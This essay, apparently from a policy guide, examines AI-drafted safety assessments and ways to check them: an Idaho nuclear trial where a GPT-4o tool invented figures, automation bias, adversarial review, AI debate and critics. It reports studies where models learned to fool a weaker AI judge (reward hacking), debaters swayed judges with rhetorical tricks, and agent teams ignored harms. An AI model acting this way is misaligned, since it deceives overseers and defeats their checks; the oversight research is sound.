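Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research laboratory, has described in detail what its experts found in an AI-drafted safety document. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a Microsoft tool to draft one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis. The chapter describes the plant and the site and summarizes the case for their safety. The plant was a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside a real test facility. The tool was unfinished. It ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, because no newer generation had yet been approved for the secure government cloud.

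The team first compared the tool with two newer chatbots on a single section, about the major structures. The design document limits leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second under test pressure. Both chatbots reported this correctly. The Microsoft tool gave 10,500, a figure that appeared in none of the source documents. ChatGPT, for its part, left out the system that shuts the reactor down in an emergency. The team scored each text from 1 to 5:

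| | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical detail | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceable citations | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The newer models clearly did better, and a trial today would probably produce fewer false numbers. But Claude's perfect score was for one section of one chapter, and according to the report, no objective standard exists for judging such texts.

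The team also varied how closely a passage in the source documents had to match the request before the tool could use it. With a loose setting, the draft included features common in nuclear plants, such as a secondary control centre, that did not clearly come from the documents. With the strictest setting, it left out real details, including the wind and snow loads that the buildings must bear. A commissioner who asks for fewer invented details may therefore get a draft that leaves out more of the real ones.

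Nuclear safety analysts then reviewed the whole chapter produced by the GPT-4o tool. They found that it described equipment from other types of reactor, including a system that controls the reaction with boric acid. One reviewer objected that it gave a power of 600 megawatts for a facility built for reactors of up to 20 megawatts. The chapter had few numbers and no tables or figures, partly because the software could not read the tables and images in its sources, and partly because the design was unfinished and the values were not available. The chapter was also repetitive and contained leftover instructions and scraps of conversation between the AI agents.

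Some of these errors are harder to see than others. Any reader will notice a stray instruction, and a nuclear engineer will notice the boric acid. But a leak rate of 10,500 looks just as plausible as 5,500, so only someone who checks the design document will find the mistake.

Even so, the analysts considered the chapter an acceptable first draft and estimated that it would save about half the time needed to write such a document. The report's summary of next steps describes this saving as "validated", but nobody timed the work. The analysts also had no finished chapter in the same format to compare the draft with. It is unclear whether their estimate includes the time needed to check every number against its source.

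That checking time could determine whether an AI draft saves any time overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chapter takes 100 hours to write by hand and 50 with an AI draft. If it contains 300 numbers and each takes ten minutes to check, checking adds 50 hours and the draft saves no time. Human drafts contain errors too, so a fair trial would time both routes to a checked document and count the errors left in each. The laboratory plans to use the tool next on a real test facility, which would be a good opportunity for such a trial.

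### The case against AI drafts in nuclear licensing

In a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that such projects misunderstand the purpose of a licence application, which is to make the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks. Engineers gain that understanding by working out what could go wrong, comparing designs and explaining why the chosen one is safe. If an AI system writes the explanation, the regulator may receive a complete document from a company that doesn't understand its own reactor.

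This argument doesn't depend on the AI making mistakes, so it would still apply to better models. One could reply that companies already pay consultants to write such documents, and that an engineer can learn a lot by correcting a draft. But Sinha Roy and colleagues count it in the tool's favour that the people who produced their chapter were not nuclear safety specialists, while Guerra and Khlaaf would see this as an example of the problem.

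Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that checking an AI draft properly would probably take longer than writing the document without AI, because the text is convincing and its errors are subtle. The Idaho analysts estimated the opposite, and neither side has measurements from licensing work. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a study in which experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI, but that was a different job, done with tools from early 2025. They also cite a more relevant source, a 2025 NASA review that found no studies comparing the costs of different ways to write or assess safety arguments, and none on how automation affects the people who supervise it.

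Their evidence about accuracy is weaker. They cite a test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly, and contrast this with the 95 to 99 percent reliability expected of nuclear systems. But the questions were difficult and the models had no documents to consult. A test score also can't be compared directly with the reliability of a safety system.

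AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for a ban, but the argument about understanding also supports a milder rule that the ministry could adopt at once. Under this rule, before the report goes to the minister, the responsible ecologist would explain to a colleague, without consulting the report or the AI, why the strain should die out and what would show that it won't. An ecologist who can't explain this hasn't assessed the risk, even if they have read the report.

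### Why experts accept wrong answers

All four checks rely on a person who is still looking for errors. *Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for evidence against it. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) applies decades of research on this bias to nuclear regulators. Stein works on nuclear innovation at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, and favours using AI in reviews.

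The bias takes two forms. A reviewer may overlook a problem because the AI did not flag it, or follow the AI's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Stein describes research on pilots that shows the second form. Some pilots had said that they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, but they did so in a simulator.

Most of the controlled experiments come from medicine. In a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians in 13 American states diagnosed patients from written cases. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while advice from a systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. Stein describes the harm as more than three times the benefit, which is true of the smaller gain, but the harm was only about 2.6 times the larger gain.

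Even when the biased AI explained its advice, accuracy was 9.1 points below the starting level, and the difference from the result without explanations could have been due to chance. In an older experiment with heart traces, trainee doctors' accuracy fell from 57 to 48 percent when researchers deliberately gave them wrong computer readings.

Bad advice does not always hurt more than good advice helps. Stein also reports a trial on patients with chest pain, in which help from GPT-4 raised doctors' accuracy from 47 to 65 percent for one group of patients and from 63 to 80 percent for another. Even in the 2023 trial, a simple calculation suggests that the AI's advice helps overall if bad advice is rare. If good advice adds 2.9 points and bad advice subtracts 11.3, the gains and losses cancel out when about 20 percent of the advice is bad. If good advice adds 4.4 points, they cancel out at 28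 percent.

An average is the wrong measure for the ministry, though, because the ministry decides only once about this strain, and the advisor is most likely to be wrong about whatever makes the strain unusual. A reviewer who has learned to trust the advisor on ordinary questions will also trust it about those unusual features.

Reviewers quickly learn to trust an AI advisor. If 95 percent of its findings are correct, more than a third of new reviewers will see no error in the first 20 findings they read. A regulator's review takes months, and Stein expects that time to prevent some hasty mistakes. But it also gives reviewers time to get used to the tool, lose skills they no longer practise, and assume that a colleague has done the checking. In one experiment, teams were no better than individuals at noticing irregularities that the automation had missed. Stein acknowledges that nuclear regulators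 have provided little direct evidence, because few of them use AI in this way yet.

### Controls, and the evidence for them

Stein proposes five controls. The evidence in the last column is what Stein's paper offers for each:

| Control | What the ministry would do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Form a view before seeing the AI's | The ecologist writes down a chance of persistence before opening the report | No trial of the rule itself |
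| Show uncertainty and limits prominently | The range and the main assumptions appear next to the 0.2 percent | An earlier research review and interface guidelines |
| Link every finding to its source | Each claim names a document and a page | No trial |
| Review some cases without AI | Staff assess one application in ten unaided | No trial; in aviation, practice with deliberate failures worked better than warnings |
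| Name who is responsible, and monitor reviewers | One person signs for each judgement, and the ministry tracks how often reviewers disagree with the AI | An experiment found fewer errors among people who felt personally accountable |

None of the experiments tested a control on officials reviewing a risk assessment. Accountability has the best support. It reduced both forms of the bias, but only when people felt personally responsible. Merely following a procedure did not protect them in the same way, so a form with a box marked "AI output verified" may achieve very little. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, studied accidents with Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and air defence systems. According to the summary published by their institute, CSET, organisational measures can work, but a human in the loop cannot prevent every error.

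Forming a view before consulting an AI system is sensible, but some of Stein's own evidence suggests that it won't be enough. In several studies, clinicians gave an answer, consulted a computer and could then change their answer. In 6 to 11 percent of cases, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

The rule is still useful because it leaves a record. If the ecologist writes 1 percent, reads the report and changes it to 0.2 percent, a colleague can ask which piece of evidence justified the change, and "the report seemed thorough" is not a good answer. Stein would require this only for findings that affect safety, since a second, independent assessment of everything would take as much work as doing without the AI. The ecologist also must not have heard the advisor's figure in a meeting before writing down the first estimate.

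Traceable sources make the other checks easier, whether or not they reduce automation bias. *From Data to Evidence*, by Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear, describes strict traceability as a basic requirement of nuclear licensing. But a link can also create false confidence, because a reader may assume that someone has already followed it.

To monitor whether reviewers still catch errors, Stein suggests inserting deliberate mistakes into copies of AI reports and counting how many the reviewers find. Suppose they find 16 of 20 in the first month and 8 of 20 a year later. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 2 percent of the time, so the reviewers have probably become less careful, even if the advisor's reports are as good as before.

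The same test gives a rough estimate of how many mistakes remain. If reviewers find 16 of the 20 planted mistakes, they are catching about 80 percent. If they also find 12 real mistakes, the report probably had about 15, so about three remain. This works only if the planted mistakes are as hard to find as the real ones. Changing a leak rate from 5,500 to 10,500 is a fair test, but a misspelled reactor name is too easy to spot. Some of the planted mistakes should be omissions, such as the removal of the only study that found long survival in wet soil. The person who plants the mistakes has to keep a list and remove every one before anyone uses the report.

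## Organising a review that tries to refute the assessment

Even after an ecologist has checked the report's sources and reasoning, most people who handle it will want it to be right. The minister has promised farmers cheaper fertiliser, the applicant is waiting, and the report reads well. (The bacterium case, including its numbers, is invented.) The ministry asks an ordinary reviewer whether the report is acceptable. The reviewer can approve it without proving anything, but rejecting it means extra work and an argument with colleagues.

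Reviewers miss many errors even when nobody is pressuring them. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about the failings of peer review, describes an experiment with more than 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers, and reviewers found on average between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine, depending on the paper. Errors are harder to spot in a persuasive text, and automation bias makes them harder still to spot when a machine wrote it.

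In an *adversarial review*, the reviewer's task is to find what is wrong with the assessment. If they find nothing, their answer is incomplete until they show what they tried.

### Four designs

In a *blind second assessment*, another assessor answers the ministry's question from the same dossier without seeing the first report, so that report's estimate of a 0.2 percent chance of persistence can't influence them. Suppose they arrive at 3 percent. The two assessors then compare their steps and find that the first figure assumes dry soil. If they had agreed, the ministry would have learned less, because both might have relied on the same misleading studies.

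A *refutation team* reads the report, its data and its records, then builds the strongest honest case that the conclusion is wrong. It can challenge an assumption that a second assessor would repeat, such as the assumption that a new strain will behave like its relatives.

In an *AI debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. In a *public hearing*, opposing human experts question each other in front of the people the decision affects.

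| Design | Fits best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blind second assessment | The decision depends on one estimate | Both assessors may make the same error |
| Refutation team | The report is long and makes many assumptions | The team may exaggerate or have a bias of its own |
| AI debate | The question has two clear answers and the judge can check the evidence | The more persuasive side may win |
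| Public hearing | Outsiders dispute the facts and distrust the ministry | It is slow and favours parties with money |

The ministry can combine these designs, but the blind assessment has to come first, before the 0.2 percent gets around.

### The science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed the best-known design for a public hearing. In his *science court*, advocates for each side would state their factual claims and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields. The panel would report what was known and unknown, and politicians would decide what to do. In 1976 a presidential task force under Kantrowitz recommended trying it out as an experiment. That May, Physics Today (1976) reported that the task force had not yet picked an issue for the trial or decided how much of the argument should be written and how much oral.

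Critics called the plan naive, authoritarian, unnecessary or badly structured. Values are hard to keep out of such a hearing, since someone has to decide which facts deserve one. A verdict from eminent scientists can also seem more final than the evidence justifies, although under the plan it would have stood only until new evidence appeared. By 1978 the project had stalled. *The Science Court Is Dead*, the introduction to a later symposium on the idea, says that "the marketplace for social innovation has so far largely rejected" it. Nobody ever tested it at full scale, so its political failure doesn't show whether it would have worked.

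The ministry could try something much smaller, such as a one-day hearing on how far heavy rain carries living cells. The applicant's expert and the neighbours' expert would produce a list of the points they agree on, the points they dispute, and the measurement that would settle each dispute.

### Team B

In 1976 the American government carried out an adversarial review of its estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed that the intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet progress. George Bush, then director of central intelligence, agreed to let outside experts, who became known as Team B, examine the secret data the agencies had used. His predecessor had resisted the idea a year earlier. A critical article in the Los Angeles Times (1993) points out that by 1976 President Ford faced an election and a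 strong challenge from the right wing of his party.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) assesses how both sides worked, without judging which was right about Soviet forces. Team B consisted of three teams. The committee found that the two working on technical questions contributed constructively, with give-and-take on both sides. The third dealt with Soviet objectives, and its members came from only one part of the range of opinion, which the committee thought predetermined the outcome. This team also spent much of its time criticising old estimates, although the board and the director had agreed that it would produce alternatives to the current one. The agencies sent fairly junior analysts to debate prestigious and articulate outsiders. Garbled, one-sided accounts then leaked to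 the press.

Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought a one-sided team was reasonable because its purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading. He also said that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call the panel biased. Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of opposing estimates without asking which one is accurate.

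Moynihan has a point that a team representing every opinion equally may not refute anything. But the board had decided in advance which way the estimates were wrong, and it helped choose people who would confirm this. The ministry can avoid that by setting up two small teams, one to argue that the risk is higher than stated in the report and one to argue that it is lower. Wallop's test of which estimate proved accurate would be best, but the ministry has to decide before anyone knows the answer, so it can only make the procedure fair. It should also give its teams narrow technical questions, the kind on which Team B did best.

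### AI debate before a human judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They hoped lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. In early experiments with written texts, short debates did not make judges more accurate. In later experiments, debate helped judges who could not see the disputed text, because the debaters could quote from it. The advantage shrank when judges could read the text themselves.

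The ministry currently uses a single AI advisor, and two recent experiments compared that arrangement with debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptics, to judge claims about the disease. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In another 448, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 and questions about ten little-known technologies. They made sure about half of their judges started with a false belief about the topic.

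| Experiment | AI help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single advisor | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single advisor | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both experiments, judges who heard a debate were about 9 or 10 percentage points more accurate than those who heard one advisor. The gain is useful, but the judges in the second experiment were still wrong four times in ten on questions with two possible answers.

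The lone advisor did the most damage when it was wrong and the judge was right. In the 140 such sessions in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, only 49.3 percent of judges kept the right answer. An official is in the same position if they suspect that the strain will survive and then read a fluent report that it won't.

Several judges can do better than one if they vote before discussing the case. When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised it to 65.3 percent. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. If the ministry holds a debate, five officials should write down their verdicts and their confidence before they meet to discuss it.

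#### When style wins

A debater can also win by style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had two AI systems argue over who was guilty in detective stories with known culprits. They then rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four rhetorical tricks: fixing an early impression in the judge's mind, slipping in logical fallacies, using jargon, or speaking at greater length. The side with the trick sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

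Across 369 human judges, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points toward the side that used them (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single trick had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so a typical piece of jargon may have less effect. But a system trained to win debates would also keep the tricks that sway judges. The ministry could have someone rewrite both sides' arguments in plain language and at equal length before the judges read them.

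Debate may help more during training than afterwards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares two ways of training a model on the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. When the model worked alone, its scores rose while its answers became less accurate, because it was learning to fool the judge. Accuracy stayed higher when an opponent could point out the model's errors. A commissioner can ask a developer whether it trains its models this way, but the answer won't show whether a particular report is right.

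### What AI critics catch

A single independent critique may give most of the benefit of a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI system propose answers to programming problems and logic puzzles, a second criticise them, and a weaker third decide whether the answers were correct. In three of five combinations of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Rebuttals after the first critique made no measurable difference.

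In the other two combinations, the critic didn't help. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge summarised its objections without checking them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and soil risks are harder to check than computer code. It still makes sense for the ministry to ask whether its critic knows more than the official who will read the critique, and whether that official has time to check each objection.

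Three studies from 2026 measured how many errors AI critics find by planting errors in real papers.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the paper reported every measure and exclusion. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, cheap enough to run on every file a regulator receives. But it wrote 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were correct, so sorting good objections from bad ones could cost far more than producing them.

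Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, found almost the same result in eight other subject areas. Their best system caught 71.6 percent of planted errors, and six models together caught 83.3 percent. When they offered the system to the public, users liked more of its comments than they disliked, and complained mostly about false alarms and trivial points.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5 percent of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9 percent. Most systems had false-alarm rates below 10 percent on clean copies. False citations were especially hard to catch in astrophysics. The researchers' own system, which had to fetch and read the cited papers, caught 46.7 percent of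 these, and no other system caught more than 26.7 percent. In machine learning, several ordinary models caught false citations about as well as the researchers' system did, perhaps because they knew the literature better. A critic for a report on a new strain should therefore be given the cited studies.

These critics apparently did better than the *BMJ*'s reviewers, but the papers and errors were different, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

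### Whether one AI can check another

If the advisor and its critic make the same mistakes, the critic will approve them. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measures how often copies of the same model are wrong about the same questions. The correlation between their errors was 0.68 on average. The number of independent forecasters that n correlated ones are worth is

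n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are worth about 1.4.

Using different models helps only a little, because they tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At that correlation, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

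Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The ministry should choose a critic from a different developer, but shouldn't treat its approval as independent confirmation.

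These results seem to conflict with the planted-error studies, where several models together caught many more errors than the best one alone, only because the researchers combined the answers differently. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows why the method matters, using 15 models that took the same legal test. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, so the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent.

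Using several models helps to find possible errors, but their vote is a poor way to judge whether the report is sound. If one critic out of six objects that the survival rate comes from sterilised soil, a person should look up the study, even if the other five raise no objection. The ministry will have to check more false alarms as a result.

Discussion among AI judges can make their decisions less accurate. When Carro and colleagues required three copies of one model to reach a consensus after a debate, the share of correct decisions fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. In panels without this requirement, outnumbered judges gave up their answer more often when they were right (25.8 percent) than when they were wrong (17.7 percent). But in panels of seven judges from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent.

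#### Giving one agent responsibility

An advisor may be a team of AI agents that write and review parts of a report. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such teams make the same choices as a single agent. In one task, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both goals, so the software showed which one they put first.

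Teams of agents running Claude Mythos Preview caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent running the same model. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was only 3 points, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that mutual review didn't reliably close the gap, even when the agents were instructed to look for safety problems. This held whether the agents worked in pairs, reviewed one another's work or reported to the manager. A group chat was also unreliable. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole system and able to change any part of it. A safety lead without the specification was the next best on the sepsis task but gave uneven results.

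The records suggest that the gap arose partly because agents in teams tested the complete software less often than a single agent did and, when they saw harm, were more likely to ignore it or leave it to someone else. These differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task and a smaller share on the news task.

The experiment measured how teams weighed safety against cost, and all the agents ran on Claude models, so it doesn't show how well a safety lead would find errors in a risk report. But a ministry's reviewers can divide up a report in the same way. If one checks the microbiology and another the simulation, neither may notice that the microbiology assumes wet soil and the simulation assumes dry soil. One named person should be responsible for the whole report and able to hold it back.

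### Estimating how many errors remain

If two people review the report separately, the ministry can use the overlap between their lists of errors to estimate how many errors they both missed. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to 1896, when Petersen used it to estimate the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first reviewer therefore found two-thirds of the second one's errors. If the first reviewer catches two-thirds of all errors, the total is 20 divided by two-thirds, or

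20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so about 5 remain.

Each reported error has to be confirmed before it is counted. If 5 of the first reviewer's 20 were false alarms that the second reviewer didn't share, the estimated total drops to 15 × 15 / 10, or about 23. The reviewers must also cover the same ground. If one reads mainly the microbiology and the other mainly the statistics, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high.

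Estimating the total number of errors from the overlap between two reviewers' lists gives too low a figure when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, as two AI critics with similar weaknesses will. Suppose a report contains 20 easy errors, which each reviewer has a 90 percent chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10 percent chance of finding. Each reviewer will find about 20 errors, and about 16 will be on both lists. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of 20 × 20 / 16 = 25. The reviewers have found 24 different errors between them, so only one seems to remain, when about 16 do, nearly all of them hard.

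Software engineers have compared such estimates with real inspections. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and that the estimates were substantially too low. The ministry should therefore read "about 5 remain" as "probably at least 5".

#### Checking with planted errors

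Planted errors, which the ministry can already use to monitor its reviewers, can also reveal a blind spot that the overlap hides. Before the review, an official secretly changes 10 numbers in the reviewers' copies and deletes 10 important findings. The two reviewers together catch 9 of the changed numbers but only 5 of the deletions. Of the 25 real errors they found (planted ones don't count), 18 were wrong details and 7 were omissions. The ministry can now make a separate estimate for each kind:

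| Kind of error | Share of planted errors caught | Real errors found | Estimated total | Estimated remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong details | 90% | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| Omissions | 50% | 7 | 14 | 7 |

The new estimate is 9 remaining errors instead of 5, and 7 of them are omissions. The estimate is imprecise, because catching 5 of 10 deletions is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 19 to 81 percent. The number of undiscovered omissions could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 30. Even so, the ministry has learned that its reviewers often miss omissions, and it can spend the rest of its budget on a new literature search.

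Neither method distinguishes a wrong date from a missing study that would change the decision. The ministry should count serious errors separately and send a report back if it contains even one.

### Rules for the review

Someone outside the team that wants the trial should choose the reviewers. The ministry should pay them a fixed fee whatever they conclude, since payment per error would encourage trivial objections. After the Team B exercise, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended that outside reviewers represent a broad range of views and that whoever commissions them monitor their procedures more closely. Reviewers should write down their findings before they speak to each other, to avoid conformity and because the overlap estimate depends on their working independently.

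The reviewers need everything the report's producer had, including the prompts, the simulation's code and the full records of the advisor's work. If the applicant's data are confidential, the reviewers can sign an agreement to protect them. If the applicant still refuses to share them, the review should list the claims nobody could check. The people defending the report need the same standing as the reviewers, or the ministry may repeat the agencies' mistake of sending junior staff to argue with famous opponents.

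The ministry should decide when to stop before the review begins. It might allow six weeks, then permit a second round only if the first found an error that could change the choice among its options, or if the estimates suggest that more than two serious errors remain. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, describe using the overlap estimate in a similar way to decide whether software needs another inspection. The estimate tends to understate the number of errors, so it is a better reason to continue than to stop.

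The report's producer should answer every serious objection in writing, by accepting it, rejecting it with reasons or calling it unresolved. The reviewers can reply once, and the ministry then publishes the objections and answers with the report. Publishing them together also makes a one-sided leak less damaging. If an AI advisor drafts the answers, a person who understands them should sign them, because a language model can write a plausible answer to any objection.

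### When challenge becomes delay

Reviewers who set out to refute an assessment can always find some fault with it. Tobacco companies exploited this for decades by funding research and experts who made the link between smoking and lung cancer seem unsettled. An opponent of the field trial could do the same by demanding one more study each year. The maker of a harmful pesticide already on the market could too, since it profits from every month that a review lasts.

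To limit this, the ministry can require anyone who objects to state which estimate the objection would change, the likely size of the change, and what observation would settle the matter. "The report's survival rate comes from clay, and in sandy soil it could be 40 percent" meets this standard, and a laboratory can test it in two months. "Nobody has watched this strain for 20 years" is true of every new strain. The minister can treat it as a reason for caution or a wider buffer strip, but it doesn't justify another round of review. The ministry should also ask all participants who is paying them.

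The ministry must decide in advance what happens if the dispute is still open at the deadline. It might postpone the trial of a new organism that could spread permanently. If a pesticide is already in use, it might restrict sales until the maker answers the objections. In both cases, the party that would otherwise gain from delay can't get what it wants by prolonging the dispute.

A deadline favours whoever can produce 300 pages in six weeks. That is easy for an applicant with an AI system and hard for a group of neighbours, so the ministry may have to pay for the neighbours' expert. A deadline can also shut out an objection that is late but correct. The science court's planners dealt with this by letting new evidence reopen a finding. The ministry can adopt the same rule, as long as someone who didn't take part in the dispute decides whether the evidence is new.

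## Deciding what the assessment may be used for and who answers for it

Even a reliable estimate can be an improper basis for a decision. Suppose the advisor's figure of 0.2 percent (invented, like all numbers in the bacterium case) is exactly right. A farmer next to the trial site asks why the ministry expects the strain to stay off her land, and an official replies that an AI system put the chance of spread at 0.2 percent. If that is all the official can say, the farmer has no reasoning to dispute. If the strain does reach her soil, everyone at the ministry can blame the software.

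A legitimate decision can also rest on a wrong assessment. A minister may publish the evidence, answer the neighbours' objections, take responsibility in parliament and still have underestimated the risk. Testing can make an assessment more reliable, but neither testing nor a more accurate model makes the decision legitimate. For that, someone must be able to explain the decision, the people it affects must be able to challenge it, and a person with the authority to make it must answer for it.

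### Coglianese's argument

An American court can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicted its own evidence. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, applies this test to AI in *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, published in The Regulatory Review.

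He thinks an agency can lawfully rely on an AI tool, even to help make policy, if the agency has validated the tool and keeps responsibility for the decision. If tests show that the tool does a job better than people, he thinks deliberately refusing to use it would almost certainly be arbitrary.

But an agency can measure a success rate only for a task that it repeats. Coglianese's counterexample is the national limit for ozone in the air. When he asked ChatGPT where EPA should set it, ChatGPT confidently argued for 60 parts per billion instead of the present 70. EPA sets essentially one such limit per pollutant, so there is no series of similar answers to score. EPA would lose in court if it cited only the chatbot. It would still have to do an ordinary impact analysis, which means reviewing the health evidence, comparing several possible limits (including the present one), forecasting the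 effects of each and giving reasons for its choice.

Coglianese gives a cautionary example from the health system for American veterans. Staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, asked a language model which contracts were not "directly supporting patient care" and treated those as candidates for cancellation. The model had only the wording of the contracts, which doesn't show how a hospital would manage without the service. It apparently flagged contracts for critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code later said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

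This example differs slightly from the ozone one. DOGE could have at least partly tested the model's classifications, because there were many contracts and hospital managers could have classified a hundred of them for comparison. It acted on the results without an adequate test.

### How far a one-off estimate can be tested

Nobody can score the ozone recommendation as a whole, but researchers can test some of the smaller estimates it depends on, such as how many hospital admissions a given reduction would prevent. The same is true of the ministry's report. Scoring the advisor on survival results, splitting the persistence question and removing evidence can all expose a bad estimate, but none of these checks produces a success rate for the 0.2 percent figure. The ministry therefore has to apply Coglianese's distinction between validated tools and one-off judgements to each number separately.

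One of his premises is already weakening. He writes that tools like ChatGPT predict likely words and so don't compare the consequences of different policies. But an advisor that writes a simulation, runs it with and without a buffer strip and adds up the costs has compared consequences, even if the simulation is poor. His conclusion still holds, because a court reviews the agency's evidence and reasons whether a person or an AI did the calculations. However, a document that weighs alternatives and gives reasons used to be fair evidence that officials had thought about them, and it is weaker evidence now that the advisor can write the impact analysis too.

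His claim about refusing a better tool depends on what counts as better. Suppose the advisor gets 30 of 40 laboratory questions right and a panel of ecologists gets 26. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about a third of the time. The ministry would need roughly 330 questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points. Even if it found that the advisor was better, the result would apply only to predicting survival in laboratory soil. That would be a reason to use the advisor for those predictions, but the ministry could still reasonably refuse to let it estimate damage across a region.

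### American warnings and rulings

Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules that agencies made with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which excerpts a Bloomberg report of 13 August. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to classify each public comment on a proposed rule as supportive, opposed or neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments. It also plans to draft rules with Google's Gemini, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*.

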